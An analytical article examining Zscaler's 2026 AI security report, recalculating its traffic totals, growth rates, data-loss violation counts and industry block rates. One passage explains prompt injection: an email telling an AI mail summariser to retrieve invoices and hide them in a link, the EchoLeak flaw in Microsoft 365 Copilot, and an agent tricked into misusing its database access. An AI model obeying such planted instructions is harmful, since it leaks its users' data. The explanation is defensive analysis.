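# Zscaler's 2026 research on company AI use and the attack surface: what was measured and what it shows

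## What Zscaler published, and when

Zscaler, a security company based in California, released its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* on 27 January 2026. The report covers how companies use artificial intelligence (AI) and how attackers exploit that use or adopt AI themselves. Zscaler's central claim is that AI has widened the "attack surface" of businesses, meaning all the points where an attacker could get into an organisation's systems or get data out of them. Most of the evidence is a count of the 989.3 billion requests that Zscaler's customers sent, or tried to send, to AI and machine-learning services during 2025.

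### The company and its data

Zscaler routes its customers' internet traffic through its own servers, called inline proxies, where software inspects the traffic and allows or blocks it according to each customer's rules. The product uses a design called zero trust. Otto (2026) explains in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* that the system checks whether a user or program may reach a specific resource, and does not trust anyone because of where they connect from. On older office networks, anyone who got past the check at the entry point could generally try to reach everything inside.

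SiliconANGLE put Zscaler's annual recurring revenue at $3.771 billion in the summer of 2026. CrowdStrike, a security company that plans to buy Zscaler, says Zscaler protects half of the Fortune 500 and processes more than 750 billion transactions a day. If both companies count transactions the same way, the full year of AI traffic in the report equals about a day and a third of Zscaler's current volume.

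As Zscaler handles this traffic, it collects telemetry, the records a product gathers automatically while customers use it. Telemetry has an advantage over a survey because it captures what people's machines did, not what managers remember or are willing to admit. But it covers only the roughly 9,000 organisations that pay Zscaler and generated AI traffic on its platform, and these were not selected as a sample.

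The report comes from ThreatLabz, Zscaler's research arm. Its staff hunt for new threats and analyse malware. They also help develop prototype modules for the security products Zscaler sells, and they audit the company's own infrastructure.

### What the report contains

Nineteen of the report's 48 pages cover traffic data: which AI applications customers use, how many requests and terabytes go to each, what customers block, and how use differs by industry and country. Six later pages describe attacks. In one case, North Korean operatives use generative AI to get through remote job interviews under false identities and, it seems, to write some of their malicious scripts. In another, a campaign in South Asia uses malware that receives commands from a Google spreadsheet. For these pages, analysts examined individual campaigns and pieces of code and did not use the traffic counts.

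Four more pages cover a red-teaming study of AI systems in more than 25 corporate environments. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In a companion document for Australia and New Zealand, Zscaler describes its red teaming as "authorised adversarial simulations" by ethical hackers. The study's most widely repeated result was a median of 16 minutes to the first critical failure.

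The rest of the report covers regulation, predictions, advice and products. Zscaler makes six predictions for 2026, including more autonomous attacks, more tampering with the models and datasets that companies import, and malicious "copilots" that pose as productivity assistants. The "Research Methodology" section is two sentences long and covers the number of transactions, the dates, and how many threats Zscaler's cloud blocks every day. The figure of 9,000 organisations comes from the press release.

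Zscaler sells what its report recommends. The report's checklist advises companies to inventory their AI tools, apply zero trust to every interaction with a model, inspect AI traffic inline and red-team their models, and the product pages at the back offer all of that. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Zscaler announced an expansion of its AI security products in the same week. A month later, in its quarterly results, Zscaler (2026) named AI security as one of three "growth pillars" and told investors that the report's figures showed an "urgent need for Zero Trust controls". The counts could still be accurate, and some of the advice is free to follow, such as switching off AI features until somebody has reviewed them. Zscaler's commercial interest matters more for the report's headlines and adjectives, which a vendor can choose freely.

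### How AI adds to an attack surface

An attacker can target a letting agency with fifteen staff and no AI tools through its email accounts, its laptops, its website or the database that holds tenants' bank details. If an employee then opens a chatbot account and pastes in tenants' letters to get help with the replies, an outside provider has copies of those letters even though nobody has broken in. Anyone who gets the password to that account can probably read the chat history too.

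Next, the agency's email provider switches on a feature that summarises incoming messages. This opens a different path, because anyone can send the agency an email and the AI will read it. An attacker can use prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow the attacker's instructions. The message might tell the assistant to look up recent invoices and hide their contents in a link. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is processing as one run of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Zscaler cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's data with an ordinary email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

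Finally, the agency sets up an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and connects it to the tenant database to chase late rent. The agent needs credentials, which a thief could steal. Sophos (2026), another security vendor, reported in July that attackers were targeting the access keys and permissions around AI systems. A successful prompt injection could also do more damage here than in the email summaries if the agent can change records as well as read them. Zero trust would help up to a point, because the agency could let the agent see rent balances but not bank details. It would help much less if someone tricked the agent into misusing its legitimate access.

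Traffic is an awkward measure of the attack surface. If staff ask the chatbot twice as many questions, the agency's AI traffic rises and more of its data is at stake, but an attacker gains no new way in. The agent might make forty requests a day and matter more than everything else together. Zscaler is inconsistent on this point. In the report, it tells executives that exposure "scales with volume, not intent". In the accompanying blog post, *AI is Now Default Enterprise Accelerator*, Zscaler employees Desai, Bates and Shanker (2026) write that "Risk scales with sprawl", meaning the number of applications with AI in them. Although Zscaler used volume in the headline, sprawl is much closer to the definition of an attack surface.

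### From January to November 2026

Zscaler's press release of 27 January led with a 91% rise in AI activity over one year (Zscaler, 2026). Trade journalists repeated the figure at once, including in the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Threats Loom as Enterprise Usage Jumps 91%*.

In February, ITPro published *‘They are able to move fast now’*, an article by the journalist Ross Kelly that summarised the research and drew on an interview with Deepen Desai, Zscaler's executive vice-president for cybersecurity. It probably dates from the middle of the month, because Kelly says that Google warned about malware built with its Gemini models "just last week".

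Also in February, Zscaler lowered its growth figure from 91% to 83%. A note at the foot of the press release gives the month of the change but not the day, and the only explanation is "a revised calculation". The blog post and the infographic *AI at Internet Scale* now have 83%. But the copy of the press release on Zscaler's investor site (Zscaler, 2026) still has 91% and no correction note, and the report's download page also has 91%. Zscaler repeated the 91% figure to shareholders in its quarterly results on 26 February. Articles that quote Zscaler accurately may therefore give either figure.

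On 23 November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. Otto reports that the companies expect to close the deal between August 2027 and January 2028, the second half of CrowdStrike's 2028 fiscal year, if shareholders and regulators approve. CrowdStrike publishes its own figures on how fast intruders move through a network, which would be a natural check on Zscaler's claims about speed. But the two companies were already partners with more than 2,000 customers in common, and they are now due to have one owner.

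### Who said what about malware, speed and shadow AI

Kelly's subheading at ITPro names the dangers as "Potent new malware strains, faster attack times, and the rise of shadow AI". Shadow AI means AI tools or accounts that staff use for work without their employer's approval. The article presents all three dangers as Zscaler's research, which is loosely fair. But the emphasis on each danger differs quite a lot between the report, the press release and the interview, even though Desai speaks in both the release and the interview and is an author of the blog post.

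AI-written malware is discussed mainly in the interview. Desai told ITPro that his team had started to notice "malware created using AI", which they recognised by the comments that AI coding tools typically add to a program. The report's case studies support him, but more cautiously. They describe the code as having features "consistent with" AI assistance, and say the attackers in the North Korean operation improved on what they already did "without fundamentally changing attacker objectives or techniques". The press release does not mention AI-written malware.

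"Potent" is ITPro's own word, and neither Desai's quoted remarks nor the case studies include a test of whether AI made the code more powerful. ITPro also calls one sample "AI-powered". This is very probably the sample from the South Asian campaign, where Zscaler describes a program that somebody seems to have written with AI's help. Once installed, the program fetches commands from a spreadsheet, and Desai says the attacker enters those commands.

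All three documents cover the speed of AI attacks, and the strongest claims are in the press release. Desai says there that AI has become "a primary vector for autonomous, machine-speed attacks" and that an intrusion can go from discovery to data theft "in minutes". Elsewhere in the release, Zscaler attributes almost the same sentence to the research. The report contains no such finding. In it, Zscaler writes that attacks have become "faster and more convincing" and that 2025 brought "early signs" of semi-autonomous misuse. The report's main example is one espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated 80–90% of the steps. In the blog post, which is more restrained still, Desai and colleagues write that attackers use AI "to accelerate existing tactics rather than replace them".

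ITPro wrote that "time-to-compromise is plunging", but neither its article nor the report gives an earlier measurement for comparison. The closest figure in the article is the 16-minute median from the red-team study. Zscaler's own testers produced that figure by attacking AI systems with permission, so it does not measure how quickly criminals break in. Desai's explanation in the interview was more modest. He said attackers "are able to move fast now" because AI gives them the same efficiencies that it gives everyone else.

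The sources differ most in their emphasis on shadow AI. ITPro puts it in the subheading, and Desai called it a natural by-product of the rush into AI, but the article then treats it as something sound internal controls can fix, and its warnings are about attackers. The press release does not use the term. Zscaler's concerns there are embedded AI, meaning the AI features in ordinary business software that are often on by default, and companies that have no inventory of what they run. In the report, Zscaler calls shadow AI "a key concern" but tells executives that "Approved AI is the primary risk surface", reasoning that approved tools account for most of the activity and most of the contact with company data. The difference comes only partly from the journalist, since Zscaler's own infographic calls shadow AI "a major factor" in adoption running ahead of security controls and omits the warning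 about approved tools.

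## How Zscaler counts AI use, and how fast it grew

Zscaler's total of 989.3 billion is a count of log entries. An entry can be a question someone typed to ChatGPT, an image loading on a chatbot's home page, or a grammar checker sending text while someone is still writing the sentence. By Zscaler's corrected figure, the total grew by 83% in 2025, but one grammar checker accounted for more than half of the increase.

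### From an employee's laptop to a log entry

Suppose an employee opens ChatGPT on a work laptop. The laptop sends the request to a nearby Zscaler proxy, which passes it on to OpenAI. Because the request is encrypted, the proxy could normally read little more than the domain name, chatgpt.com.

To read the rest, Zscaler has to decrypt the traffic, and Zscaler (2022), a guide for customers, explains how. The proxy opens its own connection to OpenAI's server and checks the server's certificate, a digital document that proves whose server it is. Then the proxy creates a substitute certificate for the same site, signs it with Zscaler's own key and sends it to the laptop. The laptop accepts the substitute because the employer has put Zscaler on the laptop's list of trusted issuers. The proxy now has one encrypted connection to the laptop and another to OpenAI, and between the two, Zscaler's software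 can read the full web address and everything the employee typed.

Next, the software may match the request to a named application, in this case ChatGPT, and it assigns the web address to a category, such as AI and machine learning. According to Zscaler's *Web Insights Logs*, the documentation for these records, the category can come from Zscaler's own database of addresses, another vendor's database or the customer's administrator. If neither database lists the page, a machine-learning model assigns a category based on the page's content.

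The proxy then allows the request, blocks it or shows the employee a warning. Zscaler logs the request in every case. The log entry can include the user's email address, the device, the application, the decision, the number of bytes sent in each direction and, for generative AI applications, the prompt. Zscaler stores the entries for 180 days, according to its *About Insights Logs*.

Zscaler's headline total is the number of requests in its AI category during 2025, including those that customers blocked. Zscaler could match 66.8% of them to a named application. The report's text labels the rest "General AI Applications", but the chart beside it labels them "General Browsing". The total may therefore include requests from people who were only reading an AI company's website.

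A single visit to a web page produces several log entries, because the browser fetches each item on the page with its own "GET" request and Zscaler logs each request as a transaction. Netskope, a rival proxy maker, describes this kind of raw web traffic as "noisy" in *Advanced Analytics Transaction Events* and gives administrators a summarised version by default. Zscaler appears to have used the raw count for its headline figure.

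### What the logs leave out

Zscaler can log only the traffic its customers send through its proxy. Its logs therefore don't include ChatGPT use on an employee's personal phone over the mobile network, or models that run entirely on a laptop. They only partly cover AI features inside business software. The proxy handles the employee's connection to the software, but if the software company's servers then call an AI model, that second request doesn't pass through the proxy.

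Zscaler does not decrypt all the traffic that passes through its proxy. A default rule exempts apps with certificate pinning, which reject any certificate other than one their makers chose in advance. Zscaler also cannot decrypt connections in which both sides must present a certificate. Customers can add their own exemptions, and Zscaler suggests that they start by decrypting only risky categories and later decrypt everything except finance and health sites. Programming tools can also cause problems because many keep their own list of trusted certificate issuers. Zscaler (2024) published a separate guide to help developers with this, which matters here because coding assistants are among the busiest AI applications.

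When Zscaler cannot decrypt a request, it can usually still see the domain. That is enough to count a visit to chatgpt.com, but not to tell what the employee asked or to separate an AI feature from everything else on the same domain. For example, bing.com heads the list of blocked AI domains in Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2024 AI Security Report* (2024). Bing is Microsoft's search engine and has a built-in AI assistant, so Zscaler may well have counted ordinary web searches as AI traffic.

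So the total probably misses a fair number of people who use AI and includes a lot of traffic from people who don't think they use it. In the 2024 edition, nearly a fifth of the traffic came from Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites for visitors. An employee could presumably generate Drift traffic by visiting a supplier's website.

### Grammarly's 327 billion and ChatGPT's 120 billion

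The 989.3 billion transactions a year average about 301,000 a day for each of Zscaler's roughly 9,000 organisations. In a company with 5,000 employees, that would be about 60 per person a day, which a browser could produce in a few page loads.

Grammarly, a writing assistant, had the most transactions, with 327 billion compared with ChatGPT's 120 billion. On its page in Mozilla's store for browser add-ons, Grammarly advertises real-time feedback wherever the user writes, with no copying and pasting. To provide that, the add-on has to keep sending text to Grammarly's servers as the user types. An employee spending ten minutes on an email could generate dozens of requests without thinking about AI, so the totals don't show that employees use Grammarly almost three times as much as ChatGPT.

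An employee has to decide to ask ChatGPT something, and even a question that includes an entire contract would add only a handful of entries to the log. Opening the page also takes several requests, so ChatGPT's total of 120 billion is not a count of questions. Customers blocked more than half of Grammarly's 327 billion requests, so that total doesn't measure how much Grammarly did for users.

Other companies count people or conversations, which is easier to interpret. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the security company LayerX, found that about 18% of employees write AI prompts in a given week. The average user had 36 conversations, but the less active half had 12 or fewer and the top 5% had at least 144. Zscaler's logs contain a user field, so Zscaler could presumably publish similar figures.

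Comparing the 2026 report with Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2025 AI Security Report* (2025) shows how much a single application can affect the total. The table lists the five largest applications of 2025. Codeium, now called Windsurf, is a coding assistant, and DeepL is a translator. The 2024 figures leave out January, but that month's total was very small.

| Application | Feb–Dec 2024 | 2025 | Change |
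|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 62.5 billion | 327.3 billion | +424% |
| ChatGPT | 113.9 billion | 120.2 billion | +6% |
| Codeium | 2.4 billion | 42.3 billion | +1,636% |
| DeepL | 16.0 billion | 27.8 billion | +74% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 31.6 billion | 25.5 billion | −19% |

Grammarly's traffic grew by 265 billion transactions, which was 59% of the total increase in AI traffic in Zscaler's logs. Excluding Grammarly, AI traffic grew by about 39%. ChatGPT's traffic hardly grew, and Microsoft Copilot's shrank.

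Some of Grammarly's growth may come from better labelling rather than more AI use. Zscaler matched 46.9% of AI traffic to a named application in 2024 and 66.8% in 2025, so requests once counted as "general" may now appear under Grammarly's name. Grammarly could also have changed how often its software contacts the server, which could raise the count without any increase in AI use.

In its 2025 edition, Zscaler counted 90.7 billion ChatGPT transactions in the first half of 2024. The total from February to December was 113.9 billion, which leaves only about 23 to 26 billion for the second half. Yet Zscaler wrote in the same passage that ChatGPT's popularity showed "no signs of waning". It seems very unlikely that office workers cut their use of ChatGPT by more than two-thirds that summer. A change at a few large customers, or in how Zscaler recognised the traffic, seems more likely.

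### Why 91% became 83%

Zscaler's report puts growth at 91.2%. With 989.3 billion transactions in 2025, that implies a 2024 total of about 517 billion. The corrected figure of 83% implies about 541 billion. Both versions of the press release give the same 2025 total, so the correction must have added roughly 23 billion transactions to 2024.

Zscaler's earlier editions suggest where the larger base came from. The 2025 edition reports 536.5 billion transactions from February to December 2024, and the 2024 edition reports 3.1 billion for January 2024. Together they make 539.6 billion, and growth from there to 989.3 billion is 83.3%, which matches the corrected figure. Zscaler has not published its own calculation.

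The original 91.2% is harder to reconstruct. One guess is that Zscaler left out the first three months of 2024. That would remove 3.1 billion for January, 3.7 billion for February and an unknown total for March, which would need to have been about 15 billion to produce the error. This is plausible because traffic was climbing steeply. Zscaler would also have had an April-to-December total available, since it used those months for the annual comparison in its 2025 edition.

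An older percentage was also wrong, and nobody seems to have corrected it. Zscaler wrote in the 2024 edition that monthly traffic had risen by 594.82%, from 521 million to 3.1 billion. The second number is about 595% *of* the first, so the rise was about 495%. Zscaler (2024) put "Nearly 600%" in the title of its press release.

Even the correct 83% is misleading about 2025, because 2024 began so low. Monthly traffic rose from 3.7 billion in February 2024 to a peak of 82.7 billion in July, then fell to 49 billion by December. The average month in 2025 had 82.4 billion, slightly less than July 2024. Comparing whole years includes the low months of early 2024, so it would show large growth even if traffic had stayed at its July level ever since.

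Traffic may have been almost flat during 2025. Zscaler reports 218.9 billion transactions from the United States between June and December, or 37.6% of the world total. The world total for those months was therefore about 582 billion, or 83 billion a month. The year's remaining 407 billion transactions took place from January to May, at about 81 billion a month. This calculation assumes that the country table covers all AI traffic, which Zscaler implies but doesn't state. If it does, traffic jumped at the start of the year and then levelled off.

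Zscaler also gives no customer count for 2024 in the method notes of its earlier editions. Some of the growth could come from new customers, whose employees may have used AI just as much before Zscaler began logging it.

### Which figures fit together

Zscaler's growth rates by country seem incompatible with its total of 83%. AI use grew by 106% in the United States and by 310% in India. Of the ten largest countries, only Germany, at 62%, had growth below 100%.

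The choice of months probably explains this. The country figures cover June to December 2025, while the 83% compares full years. The 2024 period in the country comparison seems to be even shorter. The growth rates imply about 106 billion transactions for the United States in that period and about 20 billion for India. Zscaler's 2025 edition gave the two countries 46.2% and 8.7% of traffic from July to December 2024. Dividing each country's transactions by its share gives a world total of about 230 billion in both cases, and the other large countries give similar totals.

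So Zscaler probably reused its July-to-December figures and compared seven months with six. If we compare monthly averages instead, growth in the United States falls from 106% to 77%, and only India, Canada, China and Brazil stay above 100%. The remaining gap is small enough that it could come from comparing part of a year with a full year.

The application percentages are harder to reconcile with the report's totals. Zscaler says that Grammarly's 327.3 billion transactions were 38.71% of the total, which implies a total of about 845 billion. ChatGPT's share implies the same total. But Zscaler counted 989 billion AI transactions overall and could match only 661 billion of them to named applications. Zscaler says it used the 661 billion for this analysis, but Grammarly's share of that would be almost half. In the 2025 edition, the application shares match the total for named applications.

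A shorter period could explain the 845 billion if Zscaler divided by about ten months of *all* AI traffic. Other data in the report seems unfinished, since the chart of AI vendors stops at November and the chart of departments is still labeled "Preliminary". But if Zscaler did use a shorter period, the report's description of the method would also be wrong.

ChatGPT's total is 120 billion in the report but 115 billion in both the original and corrected versions of Zscaler's press release, so the February correction evidently didn't cause the difference. A shorter counting period is not a good explanation either, because leaving out a few weeks should have lowered Codeium's total too, and that is 42 billion in both the report and the release.

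Zscaler's *ThreatLabz AI Security 2026* (2026), the companion document for Australia and New Zealand, repeats the main report's application totals but dates them June to December 2025. If the country table is complete, those dates can't be right, because the nineteen applications the report names add up to 620 billion, more than the 582 billion for all AI traffic in those months. The main report's full-year dates are much more likely to be correct.

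The choice of months can't explain the discrepancy for education. Zscaler reports nearly 16 billion transactions from schools and universities in 2025, up 184%, which implies between 5 and 6 billion in 2024. But the 2025 edition gave education 0.3% of 536.5 billion transactions, or about 1.6 billion, which would mean the sector grew tenfold. Zscaler may have moved customers from one industry to another and recalculated the older data. The technology sector's reported rise of 202% is close to the 218% that the two editions imply.

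None of this gives much reason to doubt the total of 989.3 billion. It is consistent with the shares by industry, and the corrected growth rate is consistent with the earlier editions. The comparisons between years are much less reliable, especially for single applications, countries and industries. A difference of ten or twenty percentage points between two of their growth rates may mean nothing.

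### More ways in, or more traffic on the same ones

Most of the added traffic does not look like a larger attack surface, because extra requests to the same application give an attacker no new way in. Grammarly alone accounts for 59% of the growth, with five times as many requests as in 2024. Those requests may put more text at risk, but probably much less than five times as much, because a writing assistant rechecks the same paragraph each time somebody changes it. The count also includes blocked requests, which makes it a worse measure of attack surface, because a customer's AI traffic rises when its staff keep trying to reach a forbidden chatbot, even if every attempt is blocked.

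The number of applications, the sprawl that Desai and colleagues warn about, may be a better measure. It rose from 875 to 3,500 in a year according to Zscaler's infographic, though the report gives the later figure as "more than 3,400".

Part of that rise may also come from Zscaler's labelling. In 2024, Zscaler advertised controls for "100+" AI applications, and it can now match a much larger share of the traffic to a named application. An application that employees had used for years could enter the count once Zscaler could recognise it. Zscaler doesn't say how many of the new entries were new products.

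The 3,400 applications are also spread across all of Zscaler's customers, and no single company has to defend nearly that many. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that organisations used an average of 10 AI applications a month. If Zscaler's customers are similar, a rise from 8 to 10 at a typical company would matter more to that company than the jump to 3,400. Zscaler's report gives only the total, although Zscaler could work out the number for each customer, because its logs record which application each request went to and whether the customer has approved it.

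## What the filters blocked, and what a data-loss violation means

Zscaler's customers blocked 39.2% of their AI requests in 2025. Many of them also use data loss prevention (DLP) filters, which inspect requests and can stop those that seem to contain sensitive data. From June to December, these filters recorded 410 million "violations" involving ChatGPT. Zscaler defines a violation as an attempt that a filter stopped, so these were not leaks, and a fair number were probably harmless.

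### How a filter recognises sensitive data

A DLP filter relies on what Zscaler calls dictionaries, each of which describes one type of sensitive data. Many dictionaries are patterns. According to Zscaler's *Understanding Predefined DLP Dictionaries*, the one for Aadhaar numbers, which identify residents of India, looks for 12 digits, sometimes with a space, full stop or hyphen after the fourth and eighth. Many other numbers have 12 digits, so the filter also applies a checksum, a calculation that every genuine number passes because the issuer chooses the last digit to fit the others.

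Payment card numbers use a checksum called the Luhn algorithm. For a 16-digit number, you double every second digit, starting with the first, and replace any two-digit result with the sum of its digits. The 16 values must then add up to a multiple of ten.

Suppose a wholesaler uses 16-digit invoice numbers, such as 4026 0731 0000 1584. This one starts with a 4, like a Visa card number. Its doubled digits add up to 27 and the others to 23, for a total of 50, which is a multiple of 10, so it passes the checksum. About one in ten of the wholesaler's other invoice numbers will pass too, because for any first fifteen digits, exactly one last digit works. If an employee pastes 500 invoice numbers into ChatGPT and asks which are overdue, the filter may mistake around 50 of them for card numbers. Cloudflare's *Predefined profiles* describes the same checksum in a competing product, so the problem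 isn't unique to Zscaler.

Zscaler explains in a blog post about card data that the filter can also check the text near a number before it reacts. That would help with the invoices, unless the spreadsheet has a column called "Visa payments", which would make the numbers look like card data. US Social Security numbers are harder to recognise because they have no check digit, so the filter can rely only on their format and the surrounding words. Lists of phrases also cause mistakes, and Zscaler warns customers that loose matching can match a phrase in an irrelevant context.

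Exact data matching, which Zscaler's *DLP Building Blocks* (2026) covers, avoids most of these errors. The company supplies its real customer records, usually in scrambled form, and the filter reacts only when a request contains one of them. But it can't protect anything the company hasn't listed. A classifier is a model that has learned from examples what source code or a medical record looks like. It is more flexible because it doesn't need a fixed format, but it can flag harmless text or miss sensitive data.

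Now suppose the wholesaler's finance director asks ChatGPT to soften a memo announcing that the Leeds warehouse will close in March. The memo could do far more damage than the invoice list, but it contains no identity numbers and matches no customer record, and a classifier trained on contracts and code would probably let it through.

Customers also decide how much sensitive data triggers a filter. In an example from Zscaler's *Understanding DLP Engines*, a company blocks uploads with five or more pieces of personal information but only sends a notification for fewer. An upload with four people's Social Security numbers would therefore get through. A lower threshold would block it but cause more false alarms.

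Whether a request counts as a violation can also depend on who sends it. In Zscaler's *DLP Policy Configuration Example*, the finance team may send card numbers and the human resources team may send Social Security numbers, while everybody else may send neither. Zscaler can check any of this only if it has decrypted the request, which it often hasn't.

### 18,033 terabytes

Zscaler reports that customers transferred 18,033 terabytes of data to AI services in 2025, 93% more than the year before. That is about 2 terabytes per organisation, or 18 kilobytes per request.

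Some of this data may never have left the companies. Zscaler's headline refers to data sent to AI tools, but the text describes data moving "between" companies and those tools, which could include chatbots' answers and the images on their websites. Zscaler also doesn't say how much of the data was sensitive. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, treated all of it as sensitive, which goes well beyond what Zscaler measured.

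Grammarly and ChatGPT together received 5,636 terabytes, or 31% of the data. Palmer also wrote that they received over half, which is an understandable mistake because Zscaler's chart shows 37.9% for Grammarly and 21.2% for ChatGPT. Those percentages imply a total of about 9,500 terabytes, so the chart probably covers only the applications that Zscaler could name.

This may also explain why the 93% growth rate doesn't match Zscaler's earlier figure. In its 2025 edition, Zscaler reported only 3,624 terabytes for February to December 2024, which would mean the volume had grown fivefold. If that figure also covers only named applications, it should be compared with 9,500 terabytes, an increase of about 160%. The 93% would then be the growth for all AI traffic, and some of the 160% would come from Zscaler recognising more applications.

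In its press release, Zscaler claims that this "massive influx" has turned Grammarly and ChatGPT into "the world's most concentrated repositories of corporate intelligence". Traffic data can't establish that, because it doesn't show what the AI companies keep. Grammarly also rechecks text after each edit, so its 3,615 terabytes could come from far less writing.

### 410 million violations

ChatGPT had 410.2 million violations between June and December 2025. Codeium, the coding assistant, had 242.3 million, followed by GitHub Copilot with 31.2 million and Claude with 14.4 million.

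The 410.2 million ChatGPT violations average about 213 per organisation per day across 9,000 organisations and the 214 days in those seven months. The average for Codeium is about 126. Zscaler doesn't say how many of the 9,000 filter ChatGPT traffic. If some don't, the average among those that do must be higher. A typical company could still be well below the average if violations are as concentrated among heavy users as the AI use that Akamai measured.

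Zscaler's AI report defines a violation as a case where policy stopped the data from leaving. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2025 Data@Risk Report* (2025) is less consistent. It describes violations in 2024 as incidents that the platform "prevented", and two pages later as data that companies leaked. Zscaler's *Configuring DLP Policy Rules with Content Inspection* also explains that a rule can either allow or block a request. If the 410 million included matches under rules that allow requests, some of the data left. Still, the AI report's definition is explicit and seems the best one to use.

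A bigger problem is that Zscaler doesn't say what counts as one violation. In its data-loss report, Zscaler found source code in 20 million emails and counted 3.2 billion violations in them, or 160 per email. Zscaler's help pages describe a setting that counts the same phone number three times if it appears three times. So the wholesaler's list of invoices might count as one violation or as fifty.

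The reported growth is wrong as well. Zscaler says that violations rose by 99.3% for ChatGPT and 100% for Codeium, and Palmer repeated both percentages. But the 2025 edition lists 2,915,502 violations for ChatGPT and 41,041 for Codeium, so the new counts are about 141 and 5,900 times as high. Zscaler seems to have divided each increase by the new count instead of the old one, a method that can't give a result above 100%. For ChatGPT, dividing the increase of 407.3 million by the new count of 410.2 million gives the published 99.3%.

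I doubt very much that employees became 141 times as careless, so a change in what Zscaler counts is a more likely explanation.

ChatGPT's traffic grew by only 6%. The 2024 figures for AI probably count requests, because the violations in the data-loss report for AI tools, other online software, email and file sharing add up to the 1.2 billion "transactions" that Zscaler says it analysed. If the 2025 figures count every match inside a request, then based on the emails, we would expect a jump of about this size. More customers may also have switched on filters for ChatGPT.

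Some of the violations can't have involved secrets. The most common type was "name leakage", and almost every business email contains a name. Governments publish the third and seventh most common types, Japanese company numbers and the US National Provider Identifiers that identify doctors and clinics. But the top ten also includes British health service numbers, medical information and credit cards, which a company would have good reason to stop.

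Grammarly handled more data than any other application but had fewer data-loss violations than Google Gemini, which ranked tenth with 841,374. It seems unlikely that people write so much less sensitive text in their emails than in ChatGPT. Customers blocked over half of Grammarly's requests, and they may not inspect the rest as closely. Grammarly also sends text in small pieces, which could keep each request below the threshold for a violation. Its low count may therefore mean that sensitive data went undetected.

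### Which applications customers blocked

Customers blocked 39.2% of requests, or about 388 billion. Grammarly accounted for 171.2 billion of them, or 44%, and customers blocked 52% of its 327.3 billion requests. They blocked 5.7 billion of ChatGPT's 120.2 billion, less than 5%. GitHub Copilot ranks above ChatGPT on the list of blocked applications, so customers must have blocked at least half of its 11.3 billion requests.

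These are shares of requests, and the shares of companies or employees could be very different. If a blocked writing assistant keeps retrying its connection to its server, a few large companies could produce billions of blocked requests without anyone noticing. Excluding Grammarly lowers the overall block rate to 33%.

The rate was 59.9% in 2024. Desai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that companies are moving towards more policy-driven control of AI. However, blocked requests rose by about 20%, from 322 billion to 388 billion. The rate fell because allowed requests nearly tripled, from 215 billion to 602 billion.

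The 2024 rate may not have been a good measure of policy. Adobe.io, a platform that supplies AI and other functions to Adobe's software, made up 68% of the blocked requests in Zscaler's ranking of AI domains that year. Software probably sent many of those requests in the background. A rule change for one such service could move the overall rate by several percentage points.

### Finance blocked 66%, not 39%

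Finance and insurance companies accounted for 39.1% of all blocked AI requests, manufacturers for 22.1%, and schools and universities for less than 1%. Zscaler misreads these figures in its text as the share of its own requests that each industry blocked. The table they come from is titled "Share of blocked AI transactions by vertical" (meaning industry), and its nine percentages add up to exactly 100% because they are shares of one total.

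If the industry figures were block rates, the overall rate would be their average, weighted by each industry's traffic. That comes to 18%, less than half of the 39.2% Zscaler reports.

The correct rates can be calculated from other figures in the report. Finance had 39.1% of the 388 billion blocked requests (about 152 billion) and 23.3% of all 989.3 billion requests (about 230 billion), which gives a block rate of about 66%. The same calculation works for every industry, assuming both sets of shares cover all AI traffic for the full year.

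| Industry | Share of all AI requests | Share of blocked requests | Recomputed block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 23.3% | 39.1% | 66% |
| Healthcare | 7.2% | 8.5% | 46% |
| Manufacturing | 19.5% | 22.1% | 44% |
| Government | 3.8% | 4.0% | 41% |
| Services | 17.3% | 13.5% | 31% |
| Others | 4.8% | 3.4% | 28% |
| Retail and wholesale | 5.0% | 2.0% | 16% |
| Technology and communication | 17.4% | 6.8% | 15% |
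| Education | 1.6% | 0.6% | 15% |

Because of this error, Zscaler describes technology companies' supposed 7% as "notably higher than many other industries", when their actual rate of 15% is among the lowest. It also suggests that schools and universities block almost nothing because their rules are still taking shape, but they block about as much as technology companies do.

Zscaler made the same mistake in the 2025 edition, where it wrote that healthcare organisations blocked "only 10.8%" and were lagging behind in securing AI tools. Their recomputed block rate for 2024 was about 67%, higher than the average for all industries.

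### Do any of the remedies work?

Zscaler's strongest claim for its advice is that the organisations that avoided incidents were the ones that introduced AI in controlled phases. Zscaler doesn't report how many organisations had incidents, or how many of those had also introduced AI this way.

Blocking is the simplest remedy. It doesn't depend on recognising sensitive data, so it would stop the memo about the warehouse as well as the invoices. It makes most sense for unreviewed tools, especially if an approved one does the same job. In 2025, Zscaler advised companies to block all AI applications first, then approve them one at a time. The 2026 edition is milder and recommends blocking or limiting unvetted ones.

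But Desai and colleagues concede that blocking "does not stop AI-driven work". They write that users often move to unapproved tools, personal accounts or AI features inside approved software, where the company may see less of what they do. They give no figures for this. Blocking chatbots also does little about AI built into software the company already uses. Cloud Security Alliance's *What AI Risks Are Hiding in Your Apps?* gives the example of a company with 20 approved applications, each of which may send data to a different language model under different privacy terms.

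Inspection lets employees keep the tool and stops only certain requests. It is probably good at catching a customer list pasted in by accident, but much worse at catching confidential plans or an employee who wants to get around it. The main drawback is false alarms. At 213 violations a day, a company that spent one minute checking each would need about three and a half hours a day. Most companies presumably don't check them all, so the false alarms burden employees whose harmless requests are blocked.

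Zscaler doesn't publish a false-alarm rate for its filters. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that of about 73,000 AI-related alerts that reached companies' security teams, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were genuine risks and 0.02% were real attacks. But coding agents doing ordinary work set off most of those alerts, so the rate for DLP filters could be quite different.

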